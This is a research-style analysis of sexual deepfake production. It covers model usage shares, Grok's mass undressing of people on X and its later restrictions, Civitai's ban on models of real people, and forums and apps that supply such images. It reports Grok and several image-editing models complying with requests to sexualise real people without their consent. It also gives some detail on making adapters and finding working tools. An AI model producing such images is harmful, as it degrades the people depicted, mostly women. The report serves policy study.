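The safeguards that developers reported don't predict how people used the models. Of the two models whose developers reported filtering, Wan has the most consistently high ratios, while CogVideoX's are all below 1. Stable Video Diffusion has one of the most detailed licence bans and a ratio of 1.90 on Reddit. Mochi 1's developer reported no safeguards, and its ratio is 0.05 both on Reddit and in the model searches. This may be partly because the models have different purposes. For instance, SeedVR2 restores existing footage and Cosmos is for robotics and other "physical AI", so neither is an obvious choice for making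 pornography. The comparison can't show which safeguards work because it covers only ten models, which differ in many ways and whose developers disclosed little.

### Evidence from 2026

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) avoid the biggest weakness of these counts by examining sexual deepfakes themselves. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, they collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes posted over 41 days early in the year on an anonymous message board where people ask for them. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each video and each fully synthetic picture. They left out photographs with only the clothing altered, because the detector often mistakes those for real.

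Wan had made 66.5% of the videos, followed by Hunyuan at 7.3%. The Stable Diffusion family had made 42.4% of the fully synthetic pictures and Flux 15.3%. SDXL was also the most common base among 4,216 fine-tuned models that people on the board had shared, at 35.9%, followed by Flux at 29.5%.

This supports part of the earlier work. Wan and Stable Diffusion lead in actual deepfakes, so general sexual content was a reasonable guide to which models matter most. It was a worse guide to the models ranked below them. Stable Video Diffusion had the largest share of sexual hits on Reddit, at 45.51%, but accounted for at most 7.3% of the videos on this board. Reddit users may have been discussing a model that few of them still used, or the two communities may have different habits.

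Cui and colleagues can't tell whether Wan is used disproportionately for abuse, because the board has no ordinary videos to compare with. Wan's 66.5% share is far above its share of ordinary results on Reddit and well below its share of ordinary videos on Civitai. They also don't separate versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, so we can't use their data to repeat that comparison. But people were still using SDXL heavily when it was over two years old, probably in part because it runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while Wan 2.1 needs 24. A model released without effective safeguards can evidently stay in use for years after better ones appear.

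The other new study, *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026), tests models directly rather than relying on what users post. The researchers gave the same prompts, most of them written to produce unsafe pictures, to 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year, with hate and self-harm rising fastest, while nudity stayed flat. The researchers think the difference arose because developers have been filtering out sexual content while paying less attention to the rest. Their own training experiment gives this some support. When they removed all the flagged pictures from the training data, nudity fell from 4.5% to 2.7% of the results.

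That explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the filtering from the trend in their results and didn't examine the 17 models' training data. The lead author works for Black Forest Labs, which provided computing power for the study and has an interest in the result because it makes Flux. The researchers also tested the models as released, without fine-tuned adapters like those people share on the message board.

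## What happened when companies changed their rules

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the filter. The effect of a rule change is easier to isolate when a company makes it to a tool people already use, because the tool and most of its users stay the same. These natural experiments are still much messier than laboratory tests, because companies tend to change their rules during scandals, when publicity and new laws also affect the numbers.

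Usable figures exist for three such changes. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI made it very easy to use Grok to undress people in images, then made it harder. In May 2025, Civitai banned AI models of real people, and a large site for sexual deepfakes closed.

### How many images Grok made

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns. Anyone can mention it in a reply, and it answers in the same thread. In December 2025 xAI gave it image editing, so a stranger could reply to a woman's holiday photograph, ask for a version in a bikini, and have Grok post the result underneath. Making and spreading such a picture now took one step on X. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that it used to take four: finding a capable tool, getting a photograph, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere.

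The abuse began before the new feature. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the tools behind these images, cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok removing women's clothes in pictures posted publicly on X. Requests for such images grew throughout December, and on the 31st Elon Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. Publicity must explain some of that jump, because people could already edit pictures with Grok before Musk's post.

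Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed what Grok's account posted over 24 hours. Bloomberg reported her figures in an article that The Star also ran as *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Conger and colleagues, writing for *The New York Times*, ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual images. They also checked a selection by hand.

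The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, then applied that proportion to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made (table in The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users, and checked 100 by hand.

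The hourly rates in the second and third rows are calculated from the totals.

| Count | Period | Share of images | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | 85% sexualised | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women | 1.8 million, or 8,300 an hour |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 65% sexualised, any person | 3.0 million, or 11,400 an hour |
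| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 53% showing people in minimal attire | No total |

The shares differ partly because Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while the Center included men and children. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier study of X, but the newspaper's separate estimate is of the same order of magnitude.

None of these figures is a count of sexual deepfakes in the strict sense. The Center's definition included swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center didn't examine the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of invented ones. Most of the images probably showed real people, though. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok were under another person's post, but that figure covers every kind of request, including questions.

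### Two disputed figures

Bloomberg reports Oh's count as 6,700 an hour, while Indicator, a publication about online deception, gives 6,700 as the total for the whole day. Bloomberg's version is almost certainly right, because 6,700 a day is about 280 an hour, far below the other two estimates.

The other disagreement is over the comparison with rival sites. Bloomberg reported that the other top five websites "averaged 79" new undressing images an hour. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* took this to mean all five combined, which would put Grok's output at about 85 times theirs. Bloomberg more likely meant 79 per site, or 395 in total, which would make the multiple about 17, so 17 is the safer figure to quote.

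Either way, the comparison covers only images that people could see on those sites. It leaves out fakes that nudification apps send privately to customers.

### The paywall and the block

X restricted Grok's image tools to paying users on 9 January (late on 8 January in the United States). The tools had been free up to a daily limit, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Critics quoted in Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026) called the change "insulting" and "not effective".

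The first criticism is understandable because X was now charging for the ability to undress strangers. The second looks wrong, at least for Grok's public account. Conger and colleagues report that the limit significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that verified users, a rough marker of paying subscribers, made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Requiring a small payment therefore stopped most of the people who had been using the tool. Paying also makes users easier to identify, which may have discouraged some subscribers from making requests they would have made anonymously.

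On 14 January X went further and announced that nobody could use Grok's account to edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Another part of the policy, as quoted by DW, blocked images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

AI Forensics sampled Grok's images again on 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10%, down from 53%. The drop came before or just as X announced the block, so the announcement can't explain all of it. The paywall alone can't either, because if subscribers had wanted the same pictures as everyone else, there would have been fewer images but about half would still have shown people in minimal attire. Either subscribers wanted different pictures or, as AI Forensics suspects, X had already begun to filter requests.

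### Why a falling share is not a falling total

A drop from 53% to 10% means four-fifths fewer sexualised images only if Grok made the same number of images in both periods. The share and the number of images can change by very different amounts, as they did in December. In a sample taken mostly before Musk's post, about half of Grok's images already showed people in minimal attire. That share changed fairly little over the next week, while the number of images rose 14-fold.

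If $V$ is the number of images and $p$ the share that is sexualised, the total is $V \times p$. Suppose Grok made 100,000 images in a day before the restrictions, of which 53,000 showed people in minimal attire. With a share of 10% afterwards, the outcome depends on the volume:

- At the same volume, there would be 10,000 such images, a fall of 81%.
- If only the verified users remained and each made as many images as before, the volume would be 22,000 and there would be 2,200 such images, a fall of 96%.
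- If the volume rose to 600,000, there would be 60,000, more than before.

The volume fell, which rules out the third case. So if both of AI Forensics' samples were representative, the number of sexualised images on Grok's public account must have dropped by more than four-fifths. That assumption is hard to check because AI Forensics' brief doesn't give the size of the January sample.

The drop could also have had causes other than X's rules. Part of the December surge was a craze that could have faded on its own. There was no comparable version of Grok without a paywall, so it isn't known how many requests people would have made by mid-January under the old rules.

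### The app and the website

X applied these restrictions to Grok's public account, but Grok also has its own app and website. After the paywall went up, people could still make pictures in the app without a subscription. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that users of both the app and the website could still generate sexual content in private.

AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with the Grok app and found that the overwhelming majority of the material showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians. This content was more extreme than what Grok had posted on X. Users had probably shared many of these conversations through public links, so the sample doesn't show what most people did with the app. Still, the same company offered a much more permissive version of the product, so someone who met the paywall on X didn't have to look for an unfamiliar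 nudification site.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how nine Reuters journalists tested the chatbot. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. With so few prompts, the drop could easily be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request.

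The journalists did not ask for full nudity, so their results don't show whether Grok would have produced it. They found that the public account was no longer producing as many images as before. By the own-tool test, xAI had made progress on the public account but very little elsewhere.

### Grok's public account in February and March

The most careful study of Grok after the restrictions came out in November 2026. Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to visit the page of Grok's recent replies at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March, and collected about 2 million conversations. They kept the 51,477 in which Grok had made an image, and could still retrieve the images for 50,041 of them.

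They then looked for conversations in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. An AI model flagged 2,643 candidates. One researcher reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the figure to 2.94%.

The true share may be somewhat higher. To test the AI model, three researchers labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had cleared. The reported error rate implies that the model missed about one case among the 100 it had cleared. At that rate, the other 47,398 cleared conversations would contain about 470 missed cases, and the share would be 4% instead of 3%. One missed case is weak evidence for a correction, but even a small error rate can noticeably change the share when nearly all the conversations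 are harmless.

The definitions behind this 3% and AI Forensics' 53% and 10% differ too much for the figures to show a decline. AI Forensics counted any picture of a person in minimal attire, even if the person was invented. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. They warn that they have no comparable data from before the restrictions and can't tell whether abuse rose or fell.

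Their data provides limited evidence about volume. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In February and March, only 2.5% of the conversations contained an image Grok had made. The tenfold difference is rough because it compares requests with results, but it fits the other evidence that far fewer people were making pictures with the public account.

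The requests had apparently changed as well. "Bikini" was one of the most common words in the December requests. By February and March, only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, which X had specifically promised to stop. Most of the others sexualised people in ways a simple rule about bikinis wouldn't cover. Users who couldn't get one kind of degrading picture seem to have settled for another from the same tool.

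A few users were responsible for many of the remaining cases. The confirmed cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active users alone for 20.3%. Because xAI hosts Grok, it could suspend these accounts. Suspending the top nine would have prevented about a fifth of the known cases, unless those users returned under other names.

Fontana and colleagues received some of their funding from Google, which competes with xAI. Their study covers only public conversations, so it has no figures for the app or website.

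### Checks from later in 2026

In June *WIRED* reviewed hundreds of public links to material made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Dozens led to sexualised pictures and videos, some made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today. People had chosen to share those links, so the proportion of sexual material among them is weak evidence about Grok's output as a whole. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that xAI then took down the material *WIRED* had found. The same month, Canada's privacy commissioner had still seen no evidence that xAI's new limits were effective, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

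By September, X had restricted Grok more tightly but still couldn't control what its users posted, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that two American states sued over Grok's deepfakes in November. None of these later checks repeated the January counts, so there is no continuous count of Grok's sexualised images through 2026.

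### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai had less control than xAI, because it could delete models from its own site but not from people's computers. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes Civitai's ban on models of real people to payment processors, which didn't want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also connect Civitai's policy changes that spring to the prospect of stricter laws. The ban evidently didn't satisfy the processors, since Civitai lost its mainstream card payments and turned to cryptocurrency.

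Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change. The company had indicated earlier in May that new rules were coming, and it gave uploaders a short period before removal. Hundreds of users organised on the chat service Discord to save the files and wrote software to copy them in batches. 404 Media used the Zurich researchers' list to find more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face.

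The 5,000 copies that a journalist could match on one site are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted. Some of the rest may also survive, because people could have kept copies on their own computers or shared them elsewhere.

A tenth of the files could also account for much more than a tenth of the use. Archivists had good reason to save the popular models first, and most of those on Hugging Face depict female celebrities. A model of a little-known streamer that few people had downloaded was probably less likely to be copied, so the ban may have protected her more than a film star. Testing this would require download figures for both the deleted and the copied files.

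The ban did make the models harder to find. People could browse for them on Civitai, but on Hugging Face the models have generic names, so searching for a celebrity doesn't bring them up, and people have to know about a separate index that the archivists maintain. 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" in May, which may still be fair for casual visitors, even though committed users can still get the models. Anyone with enough photographs could also train a replacement adapter, but that takes more effort and skill than downloading one.

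### The closure of a large deepfake site

The best-known site for sexual deepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people. A week before the shutdown, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such images a federal crime. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one event, because they were too close together to separate their effects, and measured what happened on three sites that stayed open.

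Their method, called synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without the event. For each site, they took the sections for ordinary pornography and combined them into a weighted average that matched the deepfake section's activity before 28 April. The effect in week $t$ is then

$$\text{effect}_t = y_t - \sum_j w_j x_{jt}$$

where $y_t$ is the number of posts in the deepfake section, $x_{jt}$ is the number in ordinary section $j$, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. If the two lines run together until April and then separate, the gap is the estimated effect. To judge whether a gap could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation as if each ordinary section had been the affected one. With 26 ordinary sections and one real case, the smallest possible p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

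| Site and section | Average weekly posts above or below the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Site B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Site B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Site B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |
| Anonymous message board, requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Their study rules out a general collapse, since deepfake activity clearly continued on these sites, but the evidence that the closure caused the increases is much weaker.

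At Site A, which has the clearest rules about what belongs in its deepfake section, posting began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, weeks before the vote. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the law or reacted to new British rules that took effect that month. The quick improvement of AI generators in the spring of 2025 could also explain the divergence, because it would have increased posting in deepfake sections but not in the sections for ordinary pornography. The synthetic control can't remove a trend that affects only the deepfake sections.

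The increase at Site A was also too large to consist only of people from the closed site, which had 1,880 contributors in total. Site A gained an average of 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected for 23 weeks, or about 2,560 in all. Some people may be in that figure twice, since the researchers counted anyone returning after two months as newly active. Even so, most of the closed site's contributors would have had to move to this one forum to account for the rise. General growth in sexual deepfakes explains the rise at least as well.

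Site B's results are also ambiguous, but because the significant increase was in its "AI-generated" section, which can include pictures of invented people. Its fakes and celebrities sections, which relate more closely to real people, showed no significant change. An attack or fault took the whole message board offline from 14 to 25 April, so the weeks around the event were unusual anyway. The p-value of 0.100 was the lowest possible with only ten sections to compare, but it is still weak evidence.

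The data also provide only a limited test of the law. They end in September 2025, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up the removal process that was the law's main requirement. The researchers saw no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites. They measured how users responded to news of the law.

Older cases make displacement plausible. The closed site had opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite a study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith of two large American sites for sex advertisements that closed in 2018. Within months, advertisements and visits at offshore sites rose. In the British piracy study, which two of those three researchers also worked on, blocking a single site had little effect.

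The closure may have helped victims even if posting continued elsewhere, because it removed a large archive that had been easy to find. The study counted new posts and contributors, so it doesn't show how many of the old videos reappeared or whether fewer people watched them.

### New images or moved ones

Grok's decision to loosen its rules is useful evidence on whether people switch between tools, because it added an option instead of removing one. If everyone who wanted sexualised pictures of real people could already get them, a new free tool would mostly have drawn users away from the old ones.

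Most of the sexualised images Grok posted were probably additional ones, rather than images people would otherwise have made elsewhere. Grok was posting thousands an hour, while the five leading sites in Oh's comparison together received about 395 an hour at most, so users moving from those sites could not account for Grok's total. Private nudification apps might have had enough activity, but people with a working private app had little reason to switch to one that posted their requests in public under their own account names. People probably made the additional images because doing so was free, took a few words and looked like a joke that everybody was in on.

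In the earlier formula for images prevented, this means that $N$, the number of attempts, depends heavily on how easy a tool is to use. A developer that never offers such a feature prevents images that people would have tried to make only because the feature was there, and its refusal statistics don't count them. This is the best evidence so far for the effort test, but it mostly concerns bikini pictures, and people who want explicit deepfakes may be more persistent.

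The tightening should have made it possible to measure $s$, the unknown share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere. On 9 January, a very large number of people lost a free tool, but they could still download a permissive free app from the same company. xAI knows how many of them opened the app that week, and the operators of nudification sites know whether their traffic rose. None of the studies of Grok's restrictions had either figure.

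## Who makes sexual deepfakes, and what tools they can reach

When X restricted Grok, nobody counted how many blocked users switched to another tool. That number depends on how determined the users are, and studies of the people who make sexual deepfakes and the tools they can reach provide indirect evidence about it.

People who make sexual deepfakes fall roughly into three groups, depending on how much effort they put in. Some use tools they already have, such as a chatbot. Others look for an app or website that will make what the chatbot won't. A third group, probably the smallest, train or adapt models themselves. People move between the groups. A boy whose chatbot refuses him may search an app store that evening, and some people who now train models began by asking strangers for pictures.

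### What people admit to

The most useful survey on how makers find their tools is Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024, and only 24 of them (2%) said they had used technology to make a fake nude of someone else. Of those 24, 71% had learned about the tool on social media, 53% through a search engine and 25% from a link somebody sent them. About 70% had downloaded it from an app store, and 30% hadn't needed to download anything.

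Their reasons included revenge on a bully, a dare, curiosity and arousal. If the tools were harder to find, people acting on a dare or out of curiosity might give up after an evening of failed searches, as supporters of such barriers hope, but someone seeking revenge might keep looking. With only 24 people in the sample, the true share who used an app store could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. A few also named Photoshop or a technical face-swapping program, so not everyone had taken the easiest route.

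The 2% is probably too low, because Thorn recruited the under-18s through their parents or guardians and asked them to admit to something that most of the sample thought was illegal. In *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), 55.3% of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had created at least one image with nudification tools. Under-reporting in Thorn's survey can hardly explain a gap that large.

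Steel's figure includes consensual uses, while Thorn asked only about pictures of other people. That explains some of the difference, but the figures for victims also differ. In Steel's survey, 36.3% said someone had made such an image of them without consent, compared with 6% of the teenagers in Thorn's. The spread of the tools after Thorn's survey may explain part of this gap, but a sixfold rise in victims would be surprising.

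Other surveys fit the lower figures better. In an earlier survey of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 by Thorn (2024), about one in ten knew of friends or classmates who had made fake nudes of other children. If half of all teenagers were making them, nearly everyone would know someone who had. That survey dates from 2023, so it doesn't settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. In a British survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 8% had created a deepfake of any kind, including harmless ones.

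A small minority is therefore the likelier answer, but 2% of a school with 1,000 pupils is still 20 pupils.

Surveys reveal little about how committed these people are, and interviews reveal slightly more. All ten perpetrators interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* had both made and shared images, most often by sending them directly to the victim, to her friends or family, or to their own friends. One man had posted fakes of his ex-partner on WhatsApp and thought about using pornography sites to ruin her career. Someone with that kind of grudge is unlikely to give up because a chatbot refuses. Studies that count public posts would also miss his images.

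### A tool already on the screen

Grok's public account is the best-documented tool among those people use because they are easy to reach. Of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed as abusive, 54.1% included a request for a sexualised outfit and 42.2% included a request to remove clothing or show more nudity. People made these requests publicly, which suggests that they cared more about convenience than secrecy.

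Most requests targeted a specific person. Content creators made up 25.1% of the targets, celebrities 23.9% and private individuals 22.7%. The figure for private individuals may understate the danger they face from tools like this, because anyone who wanted a fake nude of a colleague had good reason to ask somewhere less public.

### Free pages on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where anyone can try an AI model without installing it. Many are free. Running an open-weight model used to require some technical skill, but whoever builds a Space has already done that work, so a visitor only has to upload a photograph.

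In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) audited these pages for AI Forensics. They collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the finished picture, and none checked the request or the uploaded photograph. Reading the code can miss a filter that runs elsewhere, such as when a page sends its requests to an outside company that moderates them.

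The researchers therefore also tested the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven produced one. This result matters for withholding because a page with no filter of its own allows whatever its model allows. If the developers of those seven models had removed the ability before release, the people who built the pages would have had to restore it first.

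To find out what visitors actually want, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up image-editing Spaces of their own. These looked like working tools, but they only recorded each request and returned an error message. They never produced a picture. In one week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, which an AI model then sorted:

- 73% were sexual, or about 790 requests.
- 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women.
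- 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.
- 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable public figure.

The other pictures showed ordinary-looking people, but the researchers couldn't tell which were real and which were AI-generated. So they couldn't calculate an exact share for sexual deepfakes from the log.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for such pages because they hadn't advertised theirs for sexual use. The figure could also be too high. The researchers removed identical requests, but a visitor who saw the error message and tried new wording would be counted again, and people who want a nude may be more persistent than people who want to remove a background. To protect privacy, the pages didn't record accounts or internet addresses, so it isn't known how many people made the 1,081 requests.

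The experiment also missed a lot of people because it couldn't cover private or restricted Spaces, nudification apps, or models on home computers. The pages carried a notice against uploading pictures without the rights to them, which may have put off a few of the more cautious visitors.

About 3% of Grok's public image conversations in February and March produced a sexualised picture of a real person, whereas about 60% of requests on the Hugging Face pages sought to sexualise somebody in a photograph. People who want an ordinary edit can choose from many polished tools, but those who want a nude have to look for one that won't refuse, so an unmoderated page probably attracts people whose requests were refused elsewhere. This pattern is consistent with substitution, although the log doesn't record which tools visitors had used before.

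Hugging Face's rules already forbid sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests pages and identifies those that can make such images. Hugging Face could therefore find many of these pages without waiting for complaints.

### Apps that never mention nudity

People can make sexual deepfakes with app-store programs that don't advertise undressing. For *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched the Apple and Google stores for "face swap" and found 420 apps. They could test 155, because the others had disappeared, didn't work, or didn't let users combine two still pictures they supplied.

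In each app, a researcher tried to put the face from a clothed picture onto a nude body, without trying to trick the app. The researcher used four pairs of AI-generated pictures, one each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman. Face-swapping is a slightly different danger from nudification, because the user has to supply the nude picture and the body belongs to someone else, but the result can be just as humiliating for the person whose face it shows.

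| Result | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made all four images | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Blocked some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Blocked all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned nudification. The most popular app, with over 100 million installs on Android, blocked three of the four pairs but let through the one showing a man with darker skin. Eight of the 16 apps that blocked only some images failed only on a picture of someone with dark skin, so a filter that blocks most images can still leave some people unprotected.

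Daffalla and colleagues suggest that store policy may explain why the apps in Google's store did better. Google requires apps with generative AI to block restricted content, and Apple had no equally specific rule. The comparison is only suggestive, since different developers may choose different stores, but it fits the idea that a store rule can reach hundreds of small developers at once. Few of those developers are well-known AI companies, and only three of the 70 Android apps came from the United States.

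The 109 apps that made every image are about 26% of the 420 the search returned, so someone who tried the results at random would have roughly a 78% chance of finding one within five tries and 95% within ten. But 61 of the 109 charged for face swaps. For someone who can't or won't pay, the chances fall to about 45% within five tries and 70% within ten.

Real users don't choose apps at random, and the calculation leaves out apps that work some of the time. Even so, it suggests that some people will give up before they find a working app, but that anyone with an evening to spend searching could find one. A small payment may be a bigger obstacle than it seems for a 14-year-old without a bank card.

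Dedicated nudification tools are even simpler to use. An audit of 20 such websites by Gibson and others, cited by Cui and colleagues, found that they needed only a photograph and a click. Cui and colleagues also report prices as low as $0.06 an image. These tools also predate the image generators of 2022. One undressing app from 2019 already had more than 95,000 active users, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*.

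Some users don't have to search for these tools, because other users advertise them. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums for sexual AI content between June and November 2025, and found mentions of 54 commercial nudification apps. Of the 1,543 people who mentioned one, 1,021 also posted a referral link, which the apps reward with free credits. One post about an undressing bot drew 380 replies containing links.

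Mentions of the most-promoted app collapsed after it changed its terms in October 2025 to let it end rewards and cancel credits. Most of the remaining mentions were complaints. However, some users moved to other apps, and fewer mentions don't necessarily mean fewer pictures.

### Ready-made models of real people

People who train their own models are harder to stop, and others can use the models they publish. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" that had been published on Civitai by the end of 2024, before the site banned models of real people. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. In a hand-labelled set of about 2,000 models of real people from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

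Some of these people were not famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had an Instagram tag, and at least one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there. A hobbyist can make an adapter. It takes 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is expensive but available in shops.

Only 2,804 people had uploaded these models, which works out to about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Half of them had published just one model, but one person had published 975. Money doesn't seem to have been the main reason, at least on the site itself, since tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500.

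Downloads were also spread across many models. The 100 most popular accounted for about 1.4 million downloads, or 10% of the total, so removing only those would not have affected most downloads.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since a collector may have saved hundreds of files and used few of them. Not all the models were for sexual use. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid more explicit tags.

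Cui and colleagues found models through 4chan, including 1,451 that their publishers openly described as sexual. Of these, 864 were adapters for particular people. They targeted 492 different people, nearly all of them women. Almost all the sexual models came through one archive, and 63% of the models shared there had been deleted from their original site at least once.

### Asking someone else to do it

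A ready-made adapter of a film star doesn't help someone who wants a fake nude of his neighbour. If he lacks the skill to make an adapter of the neighbour, he can use an editing tool or ask a stranger to make the image. Cui and colleagues studied a 4chan board where people make such requests. A requester posts a photograph and describes what he wants, and a skilled user, known on the board as a "wizard", may post the result. Three-quarters of the requests were for images of people who weren't celebrities.

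The pictures and videos also showed mostly non-celebrities (55.8%), but that figure is less reliable because the researchers' software counted fully synthetic sexual pictures as deepfakes even when nobody had confirmed that they showed real people. Some of the non-celebrities it counted may therefore not be real people. The requests usually came with a photograph, so they are better evidence of whom people want to target.

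Two studies of 4chan disagree about how often such requests succeed.

| | Medeiros and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A recurring thread on a general board | A board for adult requests |
| Period | 165 days in 2025 | 41 days in early 2026 |
| Requests for images | 17,702 | 16,876 |
| Answered | 62 (0.4%) | 3,814 (22.6%) |
| What counted as an answer | A direct reply with an image or a resource | A sexual image of the same person anywhere in the thread |

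Much of the gap probably comes from the difference shown in the last row. Medeiros and colleagues would miss a picture that somebody posted without replying to the request. Cui and colleagues could count a picture of a celebrity that someone had posted for another reason, but their face-matching software would miss some real answers. The places they studied also differ, since one is meant for requests and the other leans towards technical discussion. The 0.4% also fits badly with another passage in the same paper, which describes most months as having three answers to between 100 and 200 requests, or roughly 2%.

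Most people who ask for a deepfake get nothing. The request board had about 410 requests a day and 93 answers. Each picture or video takes a skilled person some time, and even the most prolific provider posted only 780 items, or 19 a day. The 61 most active named providers made 20.7% of everything the researchers found. The number of people who made the rest is unknown because over 90% of posts were anonymous.

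Providers increase the number of attempts to make sexual deepfakes, as well as meeting existing demand. Requests peaked when the most prolific provider opened new threads on the board. In some threads, a provider offered a short list of sexual scenes to choose from. Some providers left contact details for paid work on private channels. Some accepted only requests for pictures of people the requester knew personally, and asked for the woman's name and her relationship to him. A provider can make the pictures more dangerous by attaching a name to them.

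### From asking to making

People whose requests go unanswered may learn to make sexual deepfakes themselves. Seventeen of the 61 active providers gave technical advice in threads. Medeiros and colleagues followed the small number of 4chan users who kept the same name across posts and found 71 who began making images during the study. Forty of them (56%) had previously exchanged posts with someone who taught or shared tools. One anonymous user wrote that he had followed the thread's guide and made an adapter of every girl he knew.

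The 56% alone does not show that teachers create makers, because there is no matching figure for people who never made an image. If half of them had also talked to a teacher, the 56% would be little evidence of the teachers' influence. People who have already decided to learn are more likely to ask for help. Named users are also unusual on a board where nearly everyone is anonymous.

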